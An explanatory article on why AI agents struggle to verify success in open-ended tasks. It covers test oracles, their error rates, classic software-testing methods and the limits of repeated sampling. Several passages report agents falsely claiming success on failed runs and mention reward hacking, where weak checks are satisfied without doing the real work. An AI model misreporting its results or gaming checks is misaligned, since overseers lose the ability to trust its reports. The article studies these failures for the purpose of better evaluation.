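# Autonomous agents that cannot check their own success in open-ended tasks

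## What it means for an agent to be able to check its success

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. It might search a codebase, run commands, query a database or draft a report. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out each action the model outputs and returns the result to the model.

A task is open-ended, as the term is used here, if the agent has no way to determine during the run whether it has finished or even whether it is getting closer. Much security and research work is open-ended in this sense, while software work often comes with a ready test of success. The term does not refer to difficulty. Finding out whether a network is secure is open-ended even if the network is simple, whereas an agent fixing an obscure bug can check its success by running the failing test again.

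### The loop and its last step

An agent plans, acts, observes the result, and then either repeats the cycle or stops. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in one file. Claude runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the code, edits it, and runs the tests again, and all three pass. It then responds in plain text without calling a tool, which ends the loop.

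The harness in this example stops when the model stops requesting tools, without checking the tests itself. It stops at the right moment only because the model had a test result to guide it. Anthropic warns that the loop can run long on a prompt like "improve this codebase", and the default settings put no limit on turns or spending.

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, separates two decisions in an agent's loop: which action to take next and whether the agent has already done enough. The second decision requires information about the result, but the usual stopping signals carry very little of it. A model can emit the word DONE or mark its own checklist as approved without pointing to any evidence. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, found that 13 of 17 widely used agent frameworks stop on a signal that the model itself generates. Three others compute the decision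 in the framework's own code, and the documentation for the last was unclear. In one run from a simulated telecoms help desk, the model declared the job done and the run ended, although the connection measured 27.5 Mbps and the requirement was at least 200.

A second model can decide whether the agent has finished. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a setup in which the user writes a goal and an evaluator model checks, each time the agent tries to stop, whether the goal has been met. If it hasn't, the evaluator sends the agent back to work. The guide recommends this for tasks with verifiable exit criteria, such as a web page reaching a performance score of 90. The user therefore still has to find a criterion that can be checked.

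### Oracles and their errors

A success oracle is whatever decides whether a result is right: a test, a proof checker, a measured outcome or a person. The word "oracle" comes from software testing. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, explain it with a function that should return true for leap years and returns false for 1900. To judge that answer, the oracle needs a source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year.

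An oracle can err by accepting a wrong result (a false acceptance) or rejecting a right one (a false rejection). The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong results it accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of right results it rejects. Someone who sees only the accepted results will care more about precision, the share of those results that are right.

In an experiment, Liu prepared 36 snapshots of agent runs in which the agent had everything it needed to finish, and 288 with a planted fault, such as evidence about the wrong entity or a missing part of the answer. A language model read the full record of each run and judged whether the agent could stop. In the table, every verdict other than "complete" counts as a rejection.

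| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to stop | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Wrong to stop | 56 | 232 | 288 |
| Total | 74 | 250 | 324 |

The false acceptance rate is 56/288, or 19%. The false rejection rate is 18/36, or 50%. Precision is 18/74, or 24%, which looks odd for a check that catches four faults in five. The explanation is the mix: Liu chose to have eight wrong snapshots for every right one, so this precision is no estimate of what a user would meet in practice. If *p* is the share of results that are right, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, then

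precision = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*].

With equal numbers of right and wrong snapshots, the same critic would reach 72% precision. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) likewise notes that, in model training, a difference in measured precision can come from the checker or from the work it is checking. Precision suffers most when the thing sought is rare. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that flag fabricated citations, puts the best independent tool at about 16% precision when 2% of entries are fabricated. The same problem affects searches for rare security flaws.

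### How a check can fall short

Sometimes there is no way to check success. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that predicts the outcome of a clinical trial. Nobody has run the trial, so there is no result to compare the prediction with. A reviewer can confirm only that the agent's cited evidence is real and its reasoning is coherent.

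More often the check is partial and can judge only some results or some properties of a result. SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair real open-source software, relies on tests that the software's developers wrote. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes these tests as necessary but insufficient, because a correct repair must pass them but an incorrect one may pass too. Its method adds tougher tests, which rejected about a fifth of the repairs that had previously passed (2,184 of 11,041), according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). The accuracy of that figure depends on the new tests. Before the main evaluation, the SWE-ABS researchers found that their added tests for 53 of 500 tasks required behaviour particular to the reference solution, and had to revise or remove them.

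A check can also return wrong verdicts. Among language models that grade mathematics answers, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports one with a false acceptance rate of 33.6% and a false rejection rate of 16.2% on a standard problem set, and another with rates of 2.0% and 39.2%. *VerifierBench* (2026) had models write small programs to check agents' work. In each condition of one batch, between 68 and 75 of the 222 programs rejected every case, right or wrong, so an agent would learn nothing from consulting them. The worker and the checker can also share an error. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which pairs one model that proposes economic theory with another that attacks it, acknowledges that neither would detect a flawed lemma common to both.

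A good oracle may exist but be too slow or expensive for an agent to use while it works. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, but an agent could not call on them after every edit. Agents commonly rely on a cheaper substitute instead. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) treats this as a problem of choosing among several cheap verifiers, using occasional feedback from the expensive oracle, while keeping both error rates below set limits. This is faster but allows some errors, and it still requires the oracle occasionally.

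### A grader that the agent cannot consult

Finally, an agent may be unable to check its success because it lacks access to the grader. Benchmark builders usually start from tasks with known answers, so evaluators can keep a hidden grader, one the agent cannot use while it works. SWE-bench Verified works this way. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reproduces a sample of GPT-5.2's reasoning on the benchmark, which includes the line "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The model had correctly inferred that a grader existed but had no way to run it.

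Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, enforced this separation with network isolation. Their agent repeatedly changed a product, and simulated users, whom it could not reach, determined whether each change had helped. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but the measured change was zero or negative in 56% of them. On a second task, where anyone could verify success from the product itself, a model judge that had made many errors on the first task accepted no false progress. The study is a small pilot with one agent, but it draws the right contrast, because the evaluators had access to the measurement throughout while the agent did not.

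A benchmark score gives the share of finished work that was right, but it doesn't show whether the agent could tell which work was right. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) separates the two by rescoring episodes. Its agents act in a simulated environment and must end each episode with a report on the result. A wrong report fails the episode even if the work is done. The paper then replaces the agent's report with the evaluator's correct one and leaves the final state unchanged, so every episode that the agent completed but misreported now passes.

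Hidden graders can be unreliable. OpenAI audited the SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests check too little. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports another audit of SWE-bench Pro, in which graders accepted wrong implementations 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. If those percentages are shares of all trials, the error rates as defined above are higher.

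### Five tasks, from a strong check to none

Ding and colleagues rank checks by whether passing entails being right and by how hard it is to pass without being right. Proof checkers rank highest, and a model's own opinion ranks lowest. The ranking applies to individual claims, so one agent's output may contain some claims backed by a strong check and others with no check at all.

When an agent writes a formal proof in a language such as Lean, the proof is code, and a program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel's acceptance is the success signal, and the agent can run the check as often as it likes. Size is not much of an obstacle. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, and *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs one independent checker accepting all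 of it in under 28 minutes. The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, so people had to do that. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) records that experts had vetted the statement and that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

An agent writing a program that must pass tests can also check its work quickly, provided it can run the tests. For the reasons above, passing them is only partial evidence of success. A fuller judgement comes from the maintainer who reads the change or from the benchmark's hidden tests, but only after the agent has submitted its work.

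Suppose an agent is searching a program for memory errors, which are flaws that let the program read or write memory it should not touch. The agent can treat a crash as a sign of success. Mughal and Bilal class crashes as an implicit oracle, because calling a crash a fault requires no description of what the program should do. The agent sees the crash directly and can keep the input that caused it as a proof of concept, which demonstrates that the flaw actually occurs. A person still has to triage the flaw, or decide how serious it is. The larger weakness is that a week without a crash doesn't show that the program is sound, because the agent may have been searching in the wrong places.

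In a penetration test, the owner of a live network authorises an agent to try to break in and report the network's weaknesses. The agent can tell whether each attempt to gain access worked, but not whether it has found every weakness that matters. The owner does not know either, which is why they ordered the test. A real intrusion months later might reveal a weakness the agent missed, but far too late for the agent to use that information. On a practice network with planted flaws, only the evaluators would have the answer key.

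The last task is to explain a scientific anomaly, such as a measurement that accepted theory does not predict. The agent succeeds if its explanation is true. The closest available signal is whether the explanation's predictions hold up in later experiments, which other people may run long after the agent has stopped. Some research tasks do come with a target, such as a score to beat, and are more like the programming case. Even without a target, parts of the work may have good checks. Ding and colleagues describe astronomy agents whose choice of what to observe is confirmed or refuted by follow-up observations, but nothing in the loop checks how the agent interprets a spectrum. They warn that readers tend to extend their trust in a checked claim to an unchecked one beside it.

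### Missing checks, missing skill and poor calibration

An agent can have the skill to complete a task and still fail because it cannot check whether its actions worked. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) tested Patrol, a fixed script that uses no language model, in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household chores. Patrol normally solves 138 of 140 games, but its success rate dropped to 35.0% when actions could fail silently. Adding a single check on the outcome of its actions raised the rate to 98.6%, or 138 of 140 games again, without making the script any more skilful. Checks do not replace skill, though, since a proof checker does not help an agent that cannot find the proof.

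Calibration is harder to distinguish from the ability to check success. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are right. This is useful, but even perfect calibration doesn't show which of those answers are wrong. Ding and colleagues distinguish a test from a confidence score by what each is computed from. A test runs the artifact itself. A confidence score is the model's estimate of its own reliability, based on similar cases, and it can stay high even when the current case differs from them in a way that matters. Good probabilities would help an agent decide when to stop, but someone has to score a run of past answers against an oracle to learn that the probabilities are good. Calibration on single answers also applies only to answers the agent has already produced, whereas the penetration tester must also judge what it has not found.

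Working without a good check affects an agent's reliability, efficiency and tendency towards reward hacking. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that agents claimed success at the end of 45–48% of failed runs in some simulated customer-service domains, compared with 3% in another. An agent with no signal of success may also stop early and leave the work to somebody else, or keep taking steps that add nothing. When Liu let agents finish only if recorded evidence supported every required claim, premature stops fell from 40 in 66 runs to none, but each run used an average of 4,653 more tokens (the units of text that models process). Reward hacking means satisfying the check without achieving what its designers meant to measure, and weak checks make this easier. *Checking the Checkers* cites tests in which text with no content raised the average false acceptance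 rate to 80.6% for one model acting as judge, and to 6.0% for the most robust of the four it lists.

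## The oracle problem in software testing

Software testers struggled with the lack of reliable oracles decades before anyone built an AI agent. A testing tool can run a program on millions of generated inputs, but it needs an oracle to decide whether each output is right. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. They call the problem a bottleneck because researchers had made far more progress on generating inputs automatically than on judging outputs.

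Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, argued that for some programs testers have no usable oracle. Sometimes nobody knows the right output, because people often write a program to find an answer they don't have. An agent predicting the result of a clinical trial that nobody has run has the same problem. In other cases someone could work out the right output, but doing so is impractical, as when checking a large simulation by hand would take years. Testers can still run such programs and inspect the output, but they can't tell a correct output from a plausible one.

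### Where an oracle gets its information

Barr and colleagues define a test oracle as a partial function that returns true or false for some runs of a program and nothing for the rest. They describe its errors by comparing it with an imagined ground truth that always gives the right verdict. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right (no false acceptances) and complete if it accepts everything that is right (no false rejections). In general an oracle cannot be both, so *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats oracles as heuristics, which help a tester decide but sometimes point to the wrong decision.

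The survey sorts oracles by the source of their information. A specified oracle checks behaviour against a formal description of what the program should do. For example, a stack is a list in which the last item added is the first removed. One early specification of a stack has a rule that adding an item and then removing one leaves the stack as it was, unless it was already full. The oracle carries out both sides of the rule on test data and compares the results. This can expose a violation of the rule even if the output looks plausible, but not a mistake in the rule itself or in behaviour that the specification leaves out. Most software has no formal specification, and those that exist go out of date quickly.

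A derived oracle draws on material such as documentation, past runs, an earlier version of the program or a second program. A tool called Daikon, for example, runs a program on many inputs and keeps every candidate rule that no run has broken, such as that a certain counter never goes negative. If a later run breaks one of these rules, the program may have a fault. But the rules describe what the program did, so a fault present in every recorded run can become a rule. A rule may also have held by accident, in which case a correct run can break it. People often fail to spot the bad rules. In one study that Barr and colleagues cite, they misclassified half of the incorrect rules that Daikon had inferred for a set of Java programs.

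Implicit oracles, such as the crash detectors common in security testing, rely on knowledge that applies to nearly all programs. They cannot detect a wrong number in an otherwise well-formed output. Even a crash is sometimes intended, for instance in a system designed to find crashes.

When no other oracle is available, a person has to judge whether the output is correct. People know things about a program's purpose that nobody has written down, so they can catch faults that no automatic check covers. But their time is limited, and they have to understand the input before they can judge the output, which is hard when automatic generators tend to produce nonsense strings. Barr and colleagues describe a study in which people judged outputs faster and more accurately when the generated strings were more readable. Other researchers asked an online crowd to judge outputs and found that the crowd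 needed enough documentation to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

Barr and colleagues counted 694 publications on the subject between 1978 and 2012. Of these, 317 concerned specified oracles, 245 derived oracles, 76 implicit oracles and 56 ways of coping without an automatic oracle. The largest group therefore relied on specifications, although Barr and colleagues reported that most testing in industry had neither formal specifications nor automated partial oracles.

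### Checking a program's outputs against each other

Metamorphic testing avoids the need for a known answer by checking how several outputs of the same program relate to one another. Adigun, Eisele and Felderer (2022) describe the steps in *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*. The tester finds a relation that any correct program must satisfy, runs the program on a source input, uses the relation to derive a follow-up input, and runs the program on that too. If the outputs break the relation, the program is faulty. The relation need not be numerical. For example, when a shopper filters an online shop's search results by region, every remaining item should have been in the original results.

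Suppose a tester wants to check a sine function without knowing the sine of 0.5 (in radians). Geometry guarantees that

sin(π − *x*) = sin(*x*).

The tester runs the program on 0.5 and gets 0.479. The follow-up input is π − 0.5, or about 2.642, and the program should return 0.479 again. If it returns anything else, the tester has found a fault without knowing the right value.

Now suppose that a sign error makes the program return −sin(*x*). It returns −0.479 both times and passes. A different relation exposes the error:

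sin(2*x*) = 2 sin(*x*) sin(π/2 − *x*).

For *x* = 0.5, the faulty program returns −0.841 for the left side, while its outputs on the right side multiply to +0.841. But a program that returns 0 for every input satisfies both relations. Each relation is necessary for correctness, but a wrong program may still satisfy a whole set of them.

*Retromorphic Testing* (Yu, Mang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a more ordinary mistake, a wrong coefficient in a program that computes a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. In a correct program, adding a constant to the first number in the signal adds the same constant to every output. The faulty program passes this test because the first number has a weight of 1 in every output, whatever the coefficient is. Adigun and colleagues note that good relations make the follow-up run as different as possible from the source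 run. Here the follow-up run changed only a part of the calculation that the fault did not affect.

Yu and colleagues address this problem by running the output through an inverse program and comparing the result with the original input. In their example, the signal 1, 0, 1, 0 came back as 0.75, 0.68, 0.5, 0.32, which exposed the fault. The same method can test a sine function by taking the arcsine of a number and then the sine of the result. But it can miss faults. If both functions work in degrees and the user expects radians, they still undo each other and the test passes.

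Real systems also vary a little from run to run, so the tester has to choose a tolerance. Adigun and colleagues simulated drones flying a route in both directions and required the two flight times to match within 3 seconds. In one run they differed by about 7 seconds, apparently because an overloaded system was slow to register that a drone had arrived. The researchers raised the tolerance to 10 seconds and saw no more failures. The change was a reasonable fix for a false rejection, but it would also let through a real fault that delays a drone by 9 seconds.

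### Comparing with past behaviour

A regression test checks whether a program still behaves as its previous version did after a change. Testers can generate such tests automatically for almost any program, since the old version supplies the expected outputs. But a generated regression test has to pass on the current code, so it can't catch a bug that the current code already contains. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) call this the Regression Only Trap in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*.

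Suppose a programmer writes a leap-year function that checks whether the year divides by 4 but forgets the exception for most century years. The function returns true for 1900. A tool that generates regression tests records true as the expected answer and uses it as the oracle, so the faulty function passes. If somebody later adds the missing rule, the test fails even though the function is now correct.

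Harman and colleagues distinguish hardening tests, which protect existing behaviour from later changes, from catching tests, which expose a bug in the change under review. They describe a tool at Meta that plants faults in code and keeps only tests that catch a fault no existing test would catch. The tests must also pass on the current code, so they guard against future bugs but do not reveal existing ones.

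### Comparing with an independent program

Davis and Weyuker proposed testing a program that has no oracle by having somebody else write a second program for the same job, which they called a pseudo-oracle. The tester gives both programs the same input and compares the outputs. Differential testing applies the idea to programs that already exist, such as rival compilers or database engines, often with random inputs. A disagreement shows that at least one program is wrong, but not which one. If the programs agree, the tester assumes that both are right.

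N-version programming uses the same comparison in a working system. Several teams write versions of a program from one specification, and the system runs them all and chooses an output by vote. Both methods depend on the versions making different mistakes. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong on the same input.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked separately and were not allowed to discuss the project. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests. The sets differed so that they would not filter out the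 same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million more inputs and compared its 241 true-or-false results for each input with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

The individual versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures had been independent at the observed rates. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed. Version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall, yet it failed on all 323 inputs where Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed.

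Some versions made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. One way to check is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0° if that point is at an end of the line and 180° if it is in the middle. The programmers of these versions forgot the 180° case. Any two programs with this omission will agree that certain straight lines are not straight, so a differential test comparing them will not reveal the mistake.

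Versions could also fail together without sharing a mistake. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, studied the faults in the same 27 programs. Many of the faults behind the joint failures looked unrelated, and some were in different parts of the programs, but they caused wrong results on the same inputs. Some cases are harder than others, and separate programmers may get the same ones wrong for different reasons.

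Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and his former students sharply criticized the experiment. They objected that the programs were small, that students had written them by a casual process, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also cited their own study, in which only one pair among 82 faults found before acceptance was identical. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They added that counting identical faults does not test whether programs fail on the same inputs, and that the UCLA study had reported no such test.

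One objection matters particularly for oracles: two programs can fail on the same input but give different wrong answers, in which case comparing them still reveals an error. Knight and Leveson originally counted two versions as failing together even if they were wrong about different values among the 241. When they repeated the vote value by value, the results were identical. This suggests that versions that failed together were mostly wrong about the same values and, since each value was either true or false, agreed on the wrong answer.

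A NASA-led group that included one of the critics also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently, after testing 20 programs on 921,000 inputs in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Both experiments used fairly small programs, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the application they had studied.

Redundancy still greatly reduced failures in their experiment. A single version failed at an average rate of 0.0007, and a vote among three versions failed at 0.00004. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed at about 0.000001. The problem is worse for life-critical software. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at the reliability such software needs.

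The same reasoning applies to any two checkers, whether they are programs, people or language models. If *a* is the first checker's false acceptance rate and *c* is the share of those wrongly accepted results that the second checker also accepts, then

share of wrong results that both accept = *a* × *c*.

Suppose each checker accepts 10% of wrong results. If their errors are independent, the second checker accepts 10% of the wrong results that the first accepts (*c* = 10%), so only 1% of wrong results get past both. If the same results fool both checkers, *c* is 100% and the second checker catches nothing the first missed. The separate error rates are the same in both cases, so someone has to run both checkers on the same wrong results and count how many both accept. A checker that only accepts or rejects can be wrong about a given result in only one way, so two checkers that are both wrong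 about it will always agree.

This old dispute has become practical again. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes that the cost of writing several versions used to discourage people from trying the method, but language models have made extra versions cheap. Mughal and Bilal warn that the versions' independence varies, and expect the most from a separately developed reference program, less from comparing existing programs, and the least from several versions written by the same model.

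### What a language model's verdict rests on

Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which a language model writes a test oracle or acts as one. They sort the oracles by the source of their authority, meaning what someone would point to when defending a verdict. They illustrate how much this source can vary with the example of a leap-year function that returns false for 1900.

| Source of authority | What the oracle would consult about 1900 | Studies |
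|---|---|---|
| Specification | A written rule about century years | 35 |
| Current code or existing tests | What the function does now | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | What the model learned in training | 17 |
| A person | A criterion that someone supplies for this judgement | 7 |
| Another implementation | A second leap-year program | 5 |
| An earlier version | What the previous release returned | 2 |
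| General signs of failure | Whether the function crashed | 0 |

The last row is zero largely because the review excluded studies where a crash is enough to show failure without the model's help. In 42 of the 83 studies, the oracle needs no external specification. This makes such oracles usable on everyday software, but leaves less to check a verdict against when someone disputes it. An agent that writes tests by reading the code it has just produced belongs in the second row, and its tests may preserve any mistakes in the code.

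It can be hard to tell from a test where its expected answer came from. A line of code requiring the function to return false for 1900 looks the same whether the model took the rule from the documentation or from memory. In 65 of the studies, the model writes something that another mechanism then checks, and in 16 it judges the output directly. Running a test by machine makes the verdict repeatable, but it adds no evidence that an expected answer from the model's memory is right. Mughal and Bilal present their ranking of sources as a conceptual argument and did not measure error rates. They accept that a well-tested second program may be a better guide than a defective specification.

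Weak or missing assertions are mentioned in 38 studies, and overly strict ones in 11. (An assertion is a condition that the test requires to hold.) These counts reflect what researchers mentioned, which may differ from how often each problem occurs. Few of the studies would have measured weak assertions well, because most compared the model's oracle with an existing one. Only 13 used mutation analysis, which means planting faults in a program to see whether the oracle catches them. For example, a leap-year test that tries only 2023 and 2024 can look much like a proper one, but it would still pass if the century rule were removed from the function.

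## Why retrying cannot make up for a faulty check

In repeated sampling, a model attempts a task repeatedly until an answer passes the check. This works if the check's only fault is that it sometimes rejects right answers, because a later right answer should get through. A check that accepts wrong answers is a bigger problem. For example, if a leap-year function is tested only on 2023 and 2024, the loop will stop at a version without the century rule, even if the next attempt would have been right.

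### Coverage and selection

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, showed how much retrying could achieve with the models of the time. They drew up to 10,000 separate answers per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer. On 128 problems from the MATH mathematics benchmark, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 82.9% coverage with 100 answers and 98.44% with 10,000.

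A user usually wants one answer, so the system has to choose among its attempts. Brown and colleagues tried taking the most common answer, taking the answer a separate scoring model rated highest, and holding a vote weighted by those ratings. Over the same range, the method that gained most went from 40.50% to 41.41%. Nearly every problem had a right answer among the attempts, but these methods often failed to select it.

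With an automatic check, higher coverage can mean more solved problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software repairs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. But the check was the benchmark's own hidden tests, which an agent would not normally have. Those tests were also inconsistent on 11.3% of the problems, so a repair could pass by chance. The results were similar when Brown and colleagues removed these problems.

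### The precision of the first accepted answer

Let *p* now be the chance that an attempt is right, with *a* and *r* still the false acceptance and false rejection rates. Assume for now that attempts are independent and that these rates stay fixed. An attempt is right and passes with probability *p*(1 − *r*), and is wrong and passes with probability (1 − *p*)*a*. Otherwise the check rejects it and the agent tries again. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an accepted answer is right is the first probability divided by the sum of the two. This is the same precision formula as before.

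The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. An agent that stops on attempt *k* has already had *k* − 1 attempts rejected. The probability of those rejections is the same whether attempt *k* is right or wrong, so it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction and cancels.

More attempts do make it likelier that the agent ends up with something. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of finishing with a right answer within *N* attempts as

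precision × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*],

where *s* is the chance that the check accepts any one attempt. The part in brackets approaches 1 as *N* grows, so precision is the ceiling.

Take a check that accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones (*a* = 0.1, *r* = 0). If one attempt in five is right, precision is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 71%. If only one in fifty is right, it is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.098), or about 17%. For the harder task, retrying has these results:

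| Attempts allowed | Coverage | Agent ends with a right answer | Agent ends with a wrong answer | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 9.8% | 88.2% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 12.1% | 59.4% | 28.5% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 0.0% |

A hundred attempts would very probably include a right answer, but the agent usually accepts a wrong one first and stops. A better check helps much more. Cutting *a* to 0.01 raises precision on this task to about 67%, although the agent then needs 34 attempts on average to accept an answer, up from 8 or 9.

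False rejections also lower precision, unless *a* is zero. A sound proof checker that rejected half of all right proofs would waste attempts, but every proof it accepted would still be right. Tests that agents write for themselves tend both to accept wrong work and to reject right work. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated such tests on 82,579 candidate repairs for 619 software tasks, excluding tasks whose bugs were easy to reproduce. Tests by GPT-5.6-sol rejected 88.57% of wrong repairs, the highest share among 12 agent set-ups, but accepted only 50.20% of right ones. If they accepted every wrong repair they did not reject, *a* would be about 0.11 and *r* about 0.5. On a task with *p* = 0.02, those average rates would give a precision of about 8%.

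### Why hard tasks suffer most

Odds show the effect of difficulty more clearly. An acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by (1 − *r*)/*a*, which is 10 for the check in the table. Odds of 1 to 4 become 10 to 4, and odds of 1 to 49 become 10 to 49. The check is equally good in both cases, but the harder task gives it far more wrong answers to let through. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical analysis of discovery by AI, argues similarly that as genuine new findings become rarer, even a small false acceptance rate can let invalid ones dominate what a system keeps.

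Retrying across a mixed set of tasks also lowers the share of accepted answers that are right. Most easy tasks get an accepted answer on the first attempt, so later attempts go mainly to the hard ones, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) models this with rates based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The check accepts every right answer and a quarter of wrong ones.

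With those values, one attempt per task leaves 56% of tasks with a right accepted answer and 11% with a wrong one, a precision of 84%. Unlimited retrying raises the share of right answers to 72%, but the other 28% of tasks all end with a wrong answer, so precision falls to 72%. The second attempt adds about 8.5 right answers and 6.1 wrong ones per 100 tasks. The third adds 2.8 right and 3.9 wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should stop after two attempts even if attempts are free. (An agent that doesn't know these rates needs a stopping rule that can work without them.)

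### What happened on real programming problems

Stroebl and colleagues also tested the limit directly. They collected at least 200 answers per problem from each model on HumanEval, and 50 on MBPP, a similar benchmark. They used the original tests as the check, then used much larger sets of hidden tests to determine which of the accepted programs were correct.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. This limits how much retrying can help. If a strong model's accuracy on one attempt is higher than the share of a weak model's accepted answers that are correct, the weak model cannot catch up, however many times it retries. Several models could not catch up with GPT-4o for this reason. The effect came largely from coding problems whose tests were poor.

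Stroebl and colleagues then gave each right answer a value of 1 and each accepted wrong answer a penalty, with no penalty for computation. The best number of attempts was often below ten. With a penalty of 4, it was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, and with a high enough penalty it was zero. But some model families did better with many more attempts, especially when the penalty was small, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

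The models were older, the problems were short, and people wrote the tests. Later work supports the ceiling but complicates the finding about weak models. Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval data and found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This appears to contradict Stroebl and colleagues because the two studies define "false positive" differently. Stroebl and colleagues count the share of accepted programs that are wrong, whereas Iyengar counts the share of wrong programs that are accepted. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to catch. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, Iyengar's error rates imply that 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's.

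*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models as both solvers and checkers on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and again found that strong solvers' errors were harder to detect. The checkers also recognised fewer right answers on hard problems, so a hard task can have a higher *r* as well as a lower *p*. But when GPT-4o filtered the answers of both Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B, the gap between the two models shrank by 75.7%. This is compatible with the upper bound, which rules out catching up only where the weaker model's precision is too low.

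*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic and manual grading. The gap between the two persisted as the number of samples grew, and false positives were more common on harder benchmarks.

### How well the assumptions hold

The derivation assumed independent attempts, which seems close to true for fresh answers to one problem. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed five sessions in which a small model answered each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. The model's success rate on a given problem varied between sessions barely more than it would by chance.

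Assuming that all problems are equally hard overstates how much retrying helps. On a set of 128 MATH problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% per attempt. If every problem had that same rate, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them at least once. The measured figure is 61%, according to Iyengar, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

The false acceptance rate also varies between tasks. In Iyengar's data on programming contests, the public tests accepted no wrong programs on most tasks and many on a few. If *a* is 0 for half of a set of tasks and 0.2 for the rest, with *p* = 0.02 throughout, unlimited retrying gives a precision of 100% on the first half and 9% on the second, or about 55% overall. Putting the average *a* of 0.1 into the formula gives only 17%. Using averages can instead overestimate precision if the hard tasks have the weak tests.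 The formula therefore needs each task's own rates, which an agent rarely has.

Running the check again may not help either, since it may accept the same wrong answer again. Iyengar compared the verdict of one language model with the majority of nine verdicts drawn from a pool of eight models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 50.7% with one verdict to 53.4% with nine. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the models' errors overlapped less, and using nine verdicts cut false acceptances by a quarter.

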